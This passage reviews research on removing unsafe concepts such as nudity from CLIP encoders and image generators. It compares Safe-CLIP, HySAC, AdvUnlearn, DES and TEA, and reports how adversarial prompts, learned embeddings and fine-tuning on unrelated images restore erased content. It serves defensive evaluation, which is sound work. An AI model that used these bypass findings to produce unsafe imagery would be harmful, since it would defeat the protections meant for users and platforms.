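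The other is to alter a harmless picture so that it leads to unsafe text. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports such an attack on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, using much larger changes of up to half the colour range. The altered pictures, combined with 1,200 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, led to 503 toxic outputs, though the prompts probably account for some of these. Adversarially trained encoders did better, but the comparison didn't include Safe-CLIP.

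Developers might be able to make a redirected encoder more robust without designing a new loss, by starting from an adversarially trained encoder. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned adversarially trained CLIP encoders for a similarity task, using adapters and ordinary pictures, and the encoders were still correct on 81% to 87% of the altered pictures. Starting Safe-CLIP's fine-tuning from a FARE encoder might also preserve some robustness, although redirection is meant to move embeddings far more than the similarity task is.

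*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes another option, which leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and alters each incoming picture to push its embedding away from where an attacker may have put it. The method is designed to prevent misclassification. With Safe-CLIP, the alteration could itself undo the redirection of an unsafe picture, so the method would also need testing on unsafe photographs that no attacker has altered.

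## What the model still holds after removal, and whether training restores it

A failed attack doesn't show whether an encoder has lost a concept or only made it harder to reach. Searches with ordinary unsafe captions and pictures are more informative because they show which differences the embeddings still preserve.

### Unsafe matches that Safe-CLIP still finds

Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct figures in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, where they used Safe-CLIP as a baseline for their own model. They measured how often a particular item ranked first for an unsafe query, using the 5,000 matched sets in ViSU's test split.

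| Query | Items searched | Item that counts as correct | CLIP | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption | Unsafe pictures | Its own unsafe picture | 73.1% | 58.0% |
| Unsafe caption | All pictures | Its own unsafe picture | 68.4% | 47.7% |
| Unsafe caption | All pictures | The safe counterpart | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe picture | Unsafe captions | Its own unsafe caption | 72.8% | 56.0% |
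| Unsafe picture | All captions | Its own unsafe caption | 67.1% | 32.1% |
| Unsafe picture | All captions | The safe counterpart | 4.6% | 19.1% |

Given an unsafe caption and only unsafe pictures to choose from, Safe-CLIP picks the right picture 58.0% of the time, compared with 0.02% for a random pick. This does not prove that the encoder still holds the unsafe concepts, because a perfectly redirected encoder would do nearly as well. Redirection moves an unsafe caption and its picture to the same neighbourhood, so they still match. Safe-CLIP matches safe captions to their own photographs among the safe ones 45.9% of the time, and perfect redirection would give roughly the same figure for unsafe captions and pictures.

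The mixed search is more informative. Under perfect redirection, an unsafe picture and its safe counterpart would have the same embedding, so each should come first in about 23% of searches. Instead, the unsafe picture comes first in 47.7% and its safe counterpart in 8.0%, a ratio of six to one, with some other picture first in the rest. Safe-CLIP's embeddings therefore still contain plenty of information that separates the two. For picture queries the ratio is only 1.7 to one, so redirection is closer to perfect there.

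Some of that information may be harmless. In a mismatched pair such as the gun and the bundt cake, an encoder that did not register the gun would still rank the generated picture first, because that picture shows a child, so the six-to-one ratio probably overstates how much unsafe content survives. A closely matched set such as NSFWCaps would give a cleaner measurement, but Yousaf and colleagues reported only how often the safe photograph came first, not how often the unsafe picture did.

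The search results also don't reliably predict what a generator would draw. A search compares distances between embeddings, so the unsafe picture can still be nearest even if all the embeddings have moved, whereas a frozen generator responds to their positions. Safe-CLIP cut the share of unsafe images generated from ViSU's captions to 3.6%, so an embedding can evidently keep enough detail for a search to find an unsafe picture without causing the generator to draw one.

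None of this shows what the inner layers represent. A more direct check would be to train a classifier to tell safe inputs from unsafe ones using the encoder's own vectors, much as *TEA* does for prompts. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues used a simpler measure, the distance of each embedding from a central reference point. This distance doesn't separate safe from unsafe items in either Safe-CLIP or CLIP. Since CLIP certainly holds the concepts, the Safe-CLIP result isn't evidence of removal.

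### HySAC and the case for recognising unsafe content

Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues think that an encoder should recognise unsafe content instead of unlearning it. This is a change of direction for three of the five, who also worked on Safe-CLIP. They mainly argue that an encoder trained to treat unsafe inputs as safe cannot flag them, so it is useless to a moderator. It also hides flaws in the training data that developers might want to find. An encoder that separates safe from unsafe content could help a search engine avoid unsafe results and a moderator find them.

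Their model, HySAC (Hyperbolic Safety-Aware CLIP), places embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the available room grows very quickly with distance from the origin. Each point has coordinates p₁ to pₙ and an extra coordinate p₀ that depends on the others. For a curvature of −1,

p₀ = √(1 + p₁² + … + pₙ²)

d(p, q) = arccosh(p₀q₀ − p₁q₁ − … − pₙqₙ)

where d is the distance between two points. Take two points whose ordinary coordinates have length 10 and point in perpendicular directions. Each is 3.0 from the origin, and they are 5.3 from each other, so the direct route is 89% as long as the detour through the origin. In flat space it would be 71%. Distances therefore behave a bit like those in a tree, where the way from one branch to another leads back towards the trunk. This makes the space a good fit for hierarchies, with general things near the origin and specific ones further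 out.

HySAC treats safety as such a hierarchy. Safe captions belong closest to the origin, followed by safe pictures, unsafe captions and unsafe pictures. The reasoning is that a picture is more specific than its caption, and that an unsafe scene (for example, a table with a gun on it) is a special case of a safe one (a table).

Training enforces this order with cones. Every point has a cone that opens away from the origin, and anything more specific should lie inside it. At a curvature of −1, the cone's half-angle is arcsin(0.2/r), where r is the length of the point's ordinary coordinates. Cones therefore narrow further out, from about 24 degrees at r = 0.5 to 12 degrees at r = 1. The loss is zero for an item inside the right cone and grows with the angle by which it falls outside. HySAC uses this loss to place safe pictures in the cones of their captions, unsafe captions in the cones of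 the safe pictures, and unsafe pictures in the cones of the unsafe captions. It also has contrastive losses, one of which matches unsafe captions to their own unsafe pictures. Safe-CLIP has no such loss.

At search time, HySAC redirects a query by moving its embedding toward the origin until it reaches a boundary calculated from the typical distance of safe content. The embedding's direction stays the same, which should preserve the query's subject. To look for unsafe content, the user sets the boundary further out.

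### How well HySAC works

With the safe setting, HySAC ranks the safe counterpart first for 30.5% of unsafe captions and 42.1% of unsafe pictures, far above Safe-CLIP's 8.0% and 19.1%. With the unsafe setting, it ranks the unsafe match first for 81.1% of the captions and 80.5% of the pictures, better than the original CLIP. HySAC also seems to keep its general accuracy, averaging 62.7% over five classification datasets, compared with 59.7% for CLIP and 59.8% for Safe-CLIP.

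HySAC also retrieves unsafe captions less often than Safe-CLIP when the queries are real photographs. With nude photographs from NudeNet's data, HySAC ranked an unsafe caption first 15.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% for Safe-CLIP. For SMID's pictures, the rates were 2.1% and 34.4%. However, moving a query towards the origin could simply make the results more generic. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues couldn't check whether the safe results were relevant, because no dataset pairs real unsafe photographs with safe alternatives.

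Hyperbolic space alone doesn't explain HySAC's improvement. A model trained with Safe-CLIP's losses in hyperbolic space ranked the safe counterpart first for only 5.1% of unsafe captions, less often than ordinary Safe-CLIP did. Dropping the loss that places unsafe captions in the cones of safe pictures cut HySAC's score from 30.5% to 1.4%. HySAC is also sensitive to its settings, as making the cones 25% wider reduced its score for unsafe pictures from 42.1% to 3.6%.

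HySAC can also act as a classifier that flags any picture whose embedding is far enough from the origin. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues report that it caught 99.5% of the unsafe pictures from NudeNet's data. On a mixed set of 442 safe and unsafe pictures, they report that it missed 6.8% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe ones. Their supplement shows that these results match two different thresholds. At the threshold for the mixed-set results, HySAC caught 89.2% of the NudeNet pictures, while the NudeNet detector caught 91.2%. At the threshold that gives 99.5%, HySAC wrongly flagged 43.7% of the safe pictures in the mixed set. The classifier is useful evidence that the embeddings separate safe from unsafe content, but presenting results from two thresholds together overstates its accuracy.

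Yousaf and colleagues object that hyperbolic approaches are "currently incompatible with downstream applications". Unlike those of Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP, HySAC's embeddings aren't compatible with CLIP's, and Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues accept that the generator would need adapting to use them. The objection applies to current generators and captioning models, but not to search or moderation, where the system only compares embeddings with one another.

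HySAC could also help someone who wants unsafe content. The researchers planned to release code that omits the option to move queries outwards, and they point out that people can misuse ordinary CLIP too. But the restriction is in the code, not the weights, and the paper gives the formula for moving queries. They report no tests with adversarial inputs.

### Retraining generators on erased concepts

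Relearning is another way to test whether a concept has been deleted. If it has, the model should relearn it no faster than it would learn it from scratch. The published studies test image generators, mostly ones edited with methods such as ESD and UCE, and many use objects and painting styles instead of NSFW content. Their results therefore apply to Safe-CLIP only by analogy.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then briefly fine-tuned the models to bring the objects back. They fine-tuned either with DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a new subject from a few pictures, or by reversing the direction of ESD's training. They then checked with an image classifier whether the generated pictures showed the requested object.

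| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 46.98% | 76.68% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 58.25% | 48.80% |

Restoring one of the objects, a cassette player, took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. The speed of recovery is consistent with this, but they had no comparison model that had never learned the objects. DreamBooth is designed to teach generators new concepts, so its success is weak evidence that anything remained of the erased ones. After DreamBooth, the ESD models' average score for painting styles was 0.666, three times the original model's 0.219, which looks more like new learning from the reference pictures than recovery. The reversed ESD training gives better evidence if its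 training signal came from the erased model. The paper's notation doesn't make clear whether the signal came from the original model instead, in which case the training may have reintroduced the concept from there.

### Recovery after unrelated training

Fine-tuning on unrelated images avoids much of this problem. The model can't learn the erased concept from images that don't show it, so whatever returns must come largely from what the model still held after removal.

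*Unstable Unlearning* (2024), an early demonstration, found that fine-tuning on unrelated images could bring back celebrities, copyrighted characters and objects that had apparently been erased from Stable Diffusion v1.4. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a 2025 study by George and colleagues found that training on arbitrary concepts revived erased content with every erasure method they examined. They began with concepts close to the erased one and moved to more distant ones, so related material may have helped in some cases.

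In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.5 with several methods. They then used DreamBooth to train each model on four photographs of a dog, which are about as irrelevant to nudity as training material can be. They used NudeNet to count how often prompts produced nudity before and after this training.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts, before | After | UDA attack, before | After |
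|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 86% | 89% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 94% | 95% |
| SPM | 44% | 58% | 92% | 94% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |

Co-Erasing looked like the best of these methods at first, but 200 training steps on photographs of a dog undid most of its resistance to UDA. A developer who tested only the released model would have greatly overestimated how safe it would be once users began customising it. The dog photographs contain no information about nudity, so the result is much stronger evidence than Liu and Zhang's that knowledge of nudity had stayed in the generator.

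ResAlign, from 2025, holds up much better because it accounts for later fine-tuning while erasing the concept. It is less reliable for other concepts. When Li and colleagues erased guns, the same fine-tuning on dog images raised UDA's success rate against ResAlign from 36% to 56%.

Li and colleagues propose a different defence, SHACE, based on the generator's attention heads (small components that control which parts of the input are combined). They found that some heads barely change during fine-tuning, and that in an erased model these heads stay closer to their original behaviour than others after further training. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable cross-attention heads unchanged during erasure and makes its changes elsewhere. After the dog training, the success rate of ordinary gun prompts against SHACE rose from 0% to 6%, and UDA's rose from 10% to 16%. Without any protected heads, the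 rates rose from 0% to 34% and from 4% to 44%.

Protecting heads clearly helps, but whether they have to be the stable ones is less clear. When Li and colleagues protected 30 random heads, the dog training raised the success rate of ordinary prompts by 2 percentage points and that of UDA by 8. Under SHACE, both rose by 6 points. The random version was easier to attack before the dog training, with UDA succeeding 34% of the time, so choosing stable heads seems to matter more for the initial erasure than for how long it lasts. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that no existing method that edits a model's parameters, including SHACE, can guarantee resistance to someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

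### Learned embeddings and inverted latents

Erased concepts can also return without any change to the generator's weights. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested learned embeddings and inverted latents, which people already use to personalise and edit images. A learned embedding is a new word vector fitted to a reference picture. An inverted latent is the starting noise from which the generator would reproduce a given picture, found by running the generation process backwards.

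The researchers erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used an object detector to measure how often each one reappeared. One of the three erasure methods, Receler, includes adversarial training. In the black-box tests, they prepared the inputs on the original model instead of the one with the categories erased.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
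| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent without a prompt, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent without a prompt, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The latent results look the worst, but they are the weakest evidence about what the model still holds. The starting noise already encodes the reference picture, and no prompt pulls the result away from it, so a generator might well rebuild a picture of something it had never learned. These results matter for safety in image editing, but they don't show that the concept survived in the weights.

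Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE, which uses attention maps partway through generation to locate the erased object and then replaces that part of the unfinished picture with noise. In the white-box latent test, it reduced the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. In their main description, the attention maps come from the original, unerased model, so the system needs a model that can still recognise the concept, which fits the argument for HySAC.

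Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, come closest to separating hidden knowledge from deleted knowledge. They distinguish "avoidance", where the model steers away from a concept it could still draw, from "destruction", where it becomes unlikely to draw the concept however it is guided. To tell them apart, they tried several tests on the same models, covering ten objects and three painting styles:

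| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Extra noise | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 52.2% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
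| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 75.0% |

All figures are classification accuracies. Low accuracy means successful erasure, except in the last column, where it means damage to other concepts. "Extra noise" adds randomness at every generation step so the model explores more possible pictures. "Finishing a picture" gives the erased model an image that the original model has partly generated, stopping after 5 of its 50 steps.

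After erasure with UCE, an ordinary prompt almost never produces the erased concept, but a learned embedding does so 71.2% of the time. After gradient ascent, which directly trains the model to make the concept less likely, a learned embedding produces it only 0.6% of the time. This partly supplies the comparison that Liu and Zhang lacked, because it shows that a learned embedding can't force a concept into every generator. But the three most resistant methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, so some of their resistance may come from the models generating all images less well.

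The noise figures may overstate recovery because Lu and colleagues generated several pictures and kept the one most similar to the erased concept. For UCE, the extra noise added only 5 points to the 16.9% reached by a standard sampler that already includes some randomness.

No single test was enough to show whether a concept had been removed. STEREO resisted learned embeddings and noise, but it finished the picture as the erased concept 21.2% of the time when the original model had completed the first 10 steps instead of the first 5. In some cases, extra noise recovered an object after both learned embeddings and adversarial prompts had failed.

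### What relearning would mean for Safe-CLIP

No published study appears to have tested whether training restores the removed concepts in Safe-CLIP. The closest test is of AdvUnlearn, which also defends by fine-tuning the text encoder. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes an attempt to restore Van Gogh's style to six erased models by training small adapters in the generator. After 100 steps, AdvUnlearn still kept the style out of 72.5% of images, down from 92%. The rate fell to between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, UCE and two other methods, and from 99% to zero for CeFlune, the paper's own method.

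AdvUnlearn's result is less reassuring than it looks, because the training changed only the generator, and AdvUnlearn had never removed the style from it. The generator had to learn to interpret the altered text vectors, which may take longer than reversing an edit. The experiment doesn't show how quickly the text encoder itself would relearn the style.

Safe-CLIP's encoder would probably relearn the removed concepts quickly, because its fine-tuning adds only a low-rank correction to CLIP's weights and the search results suggest that its embeddings still distinguish many unsafe items from safe ones. A proper test would compare its relearning speed with that of an encoder that never learned them. Such an encoder may be hard to find, since the one trained on filtered data ranked nude photographs first almost as often as CLIP did.

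Anyone running an open generator can skip relearning and reinstall the original public encoder. Relearning matters more when the original encoder is private, or when a hosted service lets customers fine-tune a model but not replace its parts. A company might also accidentally weaken the redirection when it fine-tunes Safe-CLIP on its own product photographs, much as fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog weakened Co-Erasing. Repeating the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning would catch this.

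## Text encoders trained to resist attack

Safe-CLIP's training doesn't include attacks, and published adversarial prompts for nudity still succeed against it about 37% of the time on average. Three later methods reduce that average to below 2% while leaving the generator frozen. AdvUnlearn (2024) trains the text encoder against attacks. DES (2025) moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts much further than Safe-CLIP does, and TEA (2026) trains the encoder until a second network has difficulty distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones. All three mainly target nudity, which is easier than covering Safe-CLIP's twenty categories.

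### Training against attacks

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, to concept removal. Its method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between an attack step and a defence step. The attack step searches for a change to a nudity prompt that makes the defended model behave as the original model would for nudity. The defence step adjusts the encoder so that the altered prompt stops working, and the next attack targets the updated encoder.

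Let N(x, p) be the noise that the generator predicts in an unfinished picture x when it receives the prompt p through the new encoder, and N₀(x, p) the same with the original encoder. For an altered prompt p′, the defence step minimises

‖N(x, p′) − [N₀(x, ∅) − η(N₀(x, p′) − N₀(x, ∅))]‖² + γ × the average of ‖N(x, s) − N₀(x, s)‖²

where ∅ is an empty prompt, s stands for harmless prompts, and η and γ are adjustable weights. The first term comes from ESD and steers the picture away from the concept. Suppose that η is 1 and that one entry of the predicted noise is 0.5 for the empty prompt and 0.7 for the altered one. The target is then 0.3, which is as far below 0.5 as the altered prompt was above it. The second term protects ordinary use. It draws on 243 short prompts naming everyday objects, from which a language model had removed anything related to the concept.

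Both terms compare the generator's predictions, so the training signal passes through the generator even though its weights stay fixed. This avoids the weakness of Safe-CLIP's single-vector losses.

Zhang and colleagues tried several versions against UDA, the attack that optimises prompts directly on the defended model:

| Training | Part changed | UDA success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 16.70 |
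| ESD | Generator | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with attacks | Generator | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Generator | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

In the generator, preserving output on harmless prompts removed most of the robustness gained by training against attacks. Training the text encoder instead gave a much better trade-off between robustness and image quality. Plain ESD on the text encoder had the lowest attack success rate of all, but only because it badly damaged the model's images in general.

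The table has no row for a text encoder trained with the protective term but without attacks, so it doesn't show how much the attacks contribute. In a faster variant that used one search step per attack during training instead of 30, UDA's success rose from 21.13% to 28.87%, so stronger attacks in training seem to help.

They are also slow. A round of training took 79 seconds on one graphics card, and the full procedure has 1,000 rounds, or about 22 hours. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, cut this to four minutes. They argue that searches that use little compute find weak attacks because they test each candidate on too few noisy pictures. Their method, S-GRACE, uses a single noisy picture but also requires the attack's embedding to stay similar to the concept's embedding in the original encoder. UDA succeeded 12.68% of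 the time with this requirement and 73.94% without it.

Yin and colleagues also removed, one at a time, the two terms that limit how far S-GRACE moves embeddings. UDA's success rate fell to zero in both cases, but FID rose from 15 to around 90. As with ESD on the text encoder, a low attack success rate is of little value if the model can no longer generate usable images.

### One encoder, several generators

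Zhang and colleagues took the text encoder they had retrained for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used it in three related generators, without further training, to test whether one encoder can work with several.

| Generator | UDA success, original encoder | UDA success, AdvUnlearn's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 100% | 21.13% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% |
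| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% |

The encoder is compatible with all of these generators but protects some much better than others. Protogen and DreamShaper are customised models, and customising a generator changes which vectors it turns into nudity. An encoder that keeps prompts out of one generator's unsafe region may therefore map some of them into another's. Safe-CLIP's users face the same uncertainty when they pair it with a generator it hasn't been tested with.

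### DES and the most distant safe prompt

Safe-CLIP moves an unsafe caption to its safe counterpart, and SafeR-CLIP moves it to the nearest safe caption. DES (Distorting Embedding Space) moves it to the farthest one, because Ahn and Jung assumed that the further an unsafe prompt moves, the harder it will be for an attacker to bring it back.

They used 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from an existing dataset. For each unsafe prompt's vector u, they searched all the safe vectors for s*, the one with the lowest cosine similarity to u. Even these vectors turned out to have a positive similarity to the vector n of the word "nudity", so they subtracted some of that direction:

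t = s* − α · n/|n|

The result, t, is the target for the unsafe prompt. The number α sets how much to subtract. Suppose the nudity direction runs along the first axis and s* is (3, 4), so their similarity is 0.6. With α = 6, the target is (−3, 4), and its similarity to the nudity direction is −0.6. Subtracting too much would move the target into a part of the space that the generator was not trained on.

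Training uses three losses, which the researchers average over each batch. As before, T is the new text encoder and T₀ the original.

- **Unsafe loss:** 1 − cos(T(unsafe prompt), t)
- **Safe loss:** [1 − cos(T(s), T₀(s))] + [1 − cos(T(s) + α · n/|n|, T₀(s))], for a safe prompt s
- **Neutralisation loss:** 1 − cos(T("nudity"), T₀(""))

The unsafe loss moves each unsafe prompt to its target. The neutralisation loss gives the word "nudity" the same embedding as an empty prompt, so attacks such as Ring-A-Bell can extract nothing useful.

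The first half of the safe loss keeps the embeddings of safe prompts where they were. The second half adds the nudity direction to the new embedding before comparing it with the old one, so the loss depends on how close the prompt already was to nudity. For an embedding of length 1 that hasn't moved, with α = 1, the second half is 0.29 if the embedding is at right angles to the nudity direction, but only 0.11 if its similarity to that direction is 0.6. Ahn and Jung aim to hold clearly safe prompts firmly in place and leave borderline ones freer to move. The formula also lets an encoder lower the second half by shifting safe embeddings away from nudity, which offsets the added direction.

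The total loss weights the safe loss at 0.3 and the other two at 0.7. Training takes about 90 seconds and uses neither the generator nor adversarial prompts.

Because DES uses distant targets, its images may have little to do with the user's prompt. With Safe-CLIP, a request for a nude on a beach should ideally produce a clothed person on a beach. DES is not designed to preserve the rest of the prompt in this way, and in one of Ahn and Jung's examples, an adversarial prompt produces a painting of a fox. An unrelated image is acceptable when someone is trying to break the model, but less so when a user's harmless prompt resembles an unsafe one.

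Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, went a step further and dropped the target. Their encoder minimises

(distance moved by safe prompts) − λ × (distance moved by unsafe prompts)

so an unsafe prompt can go anywhere, provided that it goes far. They trained on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a site where people share prompts. On four sets of unsafe prompts that people or captioning models had written, SafeText removed between 98.7% and 99.4% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet found, compared with 88.8% to 97.2% for AdvUnlearn. Nothing in the loss guarantees a safe destination, but most of the embedding space evidently has little to do with nudity.

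### TEA and the discriminator

DES and SafeText both reward distance between vectors. TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) instead aims to remove anything in the encoder's output that identifies a prompt as unsafe. It trains a second, much smaller network, the discriminator, to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones by their vectors, and trains the encoder to make the discriminator fail.

The training data for *TEA* is tiny. A language model wrote 50 prompts containing nudity and five safe "anchors" for each, which keep the setting but add clothing, for example. The discriminator looks at the vector of each word separately and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the vector came from an unsafe prompt. The two networks take turns:

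- **Discriminator:** minimise −log D(unsafe words) − log(1 − D(anchor words))
- **Encoder:** minimise −0.5 × log(1 − D(unsafe words)) + [1 − cos(new anchor words, original anchor words)]

Each term is an average over the words. If the discriminator gives a 90% probability that a word came from an unsafe prompt, D is 0.9 and −log(1 − D) is 2.30. If it does no better than chance, D is 0.5 and the value falls to 0.69. The second part of the encoder's loss keeps the anchors near their original vectors. Without it, the encoder could make the two kinds of prompt hard to tell apart by moving safe prompts towards unsafe ones.

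The discriminator always receives anchor vectors from the current encoder. When the researchers used the original encoder's vectors instead, the discriminator became too good too quickly, and the encoder learned little from training against it.

*TEA* proves that this game has a stable end point where the two sets of vectors have identical distributions and the discriminator does no better than chance. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. The actual training takes five seconds and passes twice through 250 pairs in batches of 32, for about 16 updates. It can't get close to that end point for every possible unsafe prompt, so the proof is better read as a reason for the design than as a description of the trained encoder.

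Those 16 updates reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in images from all 4,703 I2P prompts by more than 99%, to eight. Male nudity fell about as much as female nudity, although nearly all the training prompts describe women.

The anchors' exact wording doesn't seem to matter much. When the researchers built new anchors by deleting the unsafe words without replacing them, the average success rate of three attacks rose only from 1.14% to 2.50%. They attribute the increase to prompts that remain suggestive after the deletion, such as one about taking a bath.

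### What TEA's bound guarantees

*TEA* is also the only one of the three with a mathematical bound on failure. The average risk R for unsafe prompts can exceed the risk for safe prompts by at most ½ d. This quantity is the largest difference that any classifier in a given family can achieve between the share of unsafe prompts it flags and the share of safe prompts it flags.

The proof uses the fact that R, for any set of prompts, is the average of h(z), the chance that the frozen generator draws something unsafe from the vectors z. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, a rule that flags every prompt whose h(z) exceeds t is a classifier, so the shares of unsafe and safe prompts it flags differ by at most ½ d. Averaging the flagged share over all thresholds gives R, so the values of R for unsafe and safe prompts also differ by at most ½ d.

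The bound becomes easier to use when it is written in terms of errors. Let e be the average of a classifier's miss rate and its false-alarm rate. The gap between the shares it flags is then 1 − 2e, so if the best classifier has error e,

R(unsafe prompts) ≤ R(safe prompts) + 1 − 2e

Suppose the best classifier flags 70% of unsafe prompts and 20% of safe ones. The gap is 50 percentage points, and e is 25%, the average of the 30% of unsafe prompts it misses and the 20% of safe prompts it wrongly flags. Even if safe prompts never produce an unsafe picture, the bound allows unsafe prompts to do so half the time. This is a weak guarantee, even though the best classifier is wrong a quarter of the time. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% would require the best classifier's error to be at least 47.5%, close to the 50% of random guessing.

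Even a guarantee that attacks succeed at most 5% of the time would apply only to the average across the chosen distribution of prompts, so 50 prompts in every 1,000 could still work every time.

The bound can also be very pessimistic. A classifier might separate the two sets by a difference, such as prompt length, that has no effect on whether the generator produces nudity. When separability is high, the bound therefore doesn't show whether the defence works or fails.

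### Testing separability layer by layer

*TEA* measured separability at each layer to see how much the training had changed the encoder. It averaged the vectors of each prompt's words and trained a linear classifier on half of the prompts to separate unsafe prompts from anchors. It then measured the classifier's error e on the other half, repeated this for ten random splits, and reported 2(1 − 2e). This score estimates d and runs from 0, when the classifier cannot tell the sets apart, to 2, when it separates them perfectly.

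The classifier could separate the two sets at every layer of the original encoder. TEA lowered the classifier's score at every layer, most strongly in the last few, and by more than DES did. TEA's training uses only the encoder's output, but it also changed the inner layers.

But the test doesn't establish the guarantee. The bound requires a family of classifiers that includes one that flags whatever this generator would turn into nudity, and a linear classifier is far simpler than that. A more powerful classifier might still separate the sets well. Averaging the words also discards detail that the generator can use.

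The researchers ran the same test with ordinary COCO captions in place of the anchors, and the score stayed close to its maximum of 2 for every encoder. They reasonably take this as evidence that TEA hasn't collapsed the space in general. But the result also makes the bound useless with COCO captions as the safe set, because a score of 2 allows a risk of 100%. Any assurance from the bound depends on comparing unsafe prompts with closely matched safe ones.

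### Results under attack

Three groups have run AdvUnlearn and DES on published adversarial prompts, and *TEA* also tests its own encoder. These are black-box tests with Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5. The groups used slightly different sets of attacks, and Yousaf and colleagues' average includes the sexual prompts from I2P.

| Test | AdvUnlearn | DES | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Jung | 1.44% | 0.52% | not tested |
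| *TEA* | 1.38% | 1.18% | 1.14% |
| Yousaf and colleagues | 0.4% | 1.0% | not tested |

In every row except the last, the group that ran the test also proposed the method with the lowest rate. In the last row, AdvUnlearn has a lower rate than DES. The differences are too small to rank the methods. In Ahn and Jung's test, for example, DES's rate of 0.93% on Ring-A-Bell is one prompt out of 107, and that prompt accounts for nearly half of DES's average. All three methods stop almost all of these prompts, but nobody had optimised the prompts against these methods.

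White-box attacks are a more useful test. In Ahn and Jung's tests, UDA succeeded 19.72% of the time against AdvUnlearn, 18.31% against DES, and 77.46% against Safe-CLIP. UDA's nudity set contains 142 prompts, according to Yin and colleagues, so the difference between AdvUnlearn and DES is two prompts. Both resist the attack much better than Safe-CLIP, but someone with the weights can still find wording that works for nearly one request in five.

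Attacks that rely only on the text encoder do much worse than UDA. MMA's white-box success rate was 2.73% against AdvUnlearn and 1.82% against DES, and Ring-A-Bell failed completely against both. UDA also searches through the frozen generator, which remains a weakness, though these encoders make it much harder to exploit.

Resistance to CCE, an attack that learns a new word vector instead of searching for a text prompt, is harder to assess. Ahn and Jung measured success rates of 6.15% against AdvUnlearn and 5.76% against DES, but their version of the attack was weak even against the undefended generator. Zhang and colleagues measured 39.44% against AdvUnlearn. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE is also vulnerable to CCE.

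*TEA* reports the lowest attack success rates of any method it compared under white-box versions of UDA, MMA and Ring-A-Bell. It also tested UDA on encoders trained to remove ten celebrities. UDA succeeded 4% of the time against TEA and 6% against both AdvUnlearn and DES, a difference of one image in a test of 50. *TEA* does not consider attackers who retrain the model.

DES and AdvUnlearn also did better than Safe-CLIP in Ahn and Jung's image-editing test. When MMA had access to the weights and changed only the text, it added no flagged pictures against DES, four against AdvUnlearn and 16 against Safe-CLIP. When it also changed the picture, it added eight against DES, six against AdvUnlearn and 20 against Safe-CLIP.

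### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion 3.5 processes the prompt with three text encoders: two versions of CLIP and the language model T5. TEA trains all three, each against its own discriminator.

| Attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No defence | DES | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 43.30% | 17.70% | 5.40% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 37.97% | 32.91% | 6.33% |
| P4D | 47.11% | 23.97% | 10.74% |
| Average | 42.79% | 24.86% | 7.49% |

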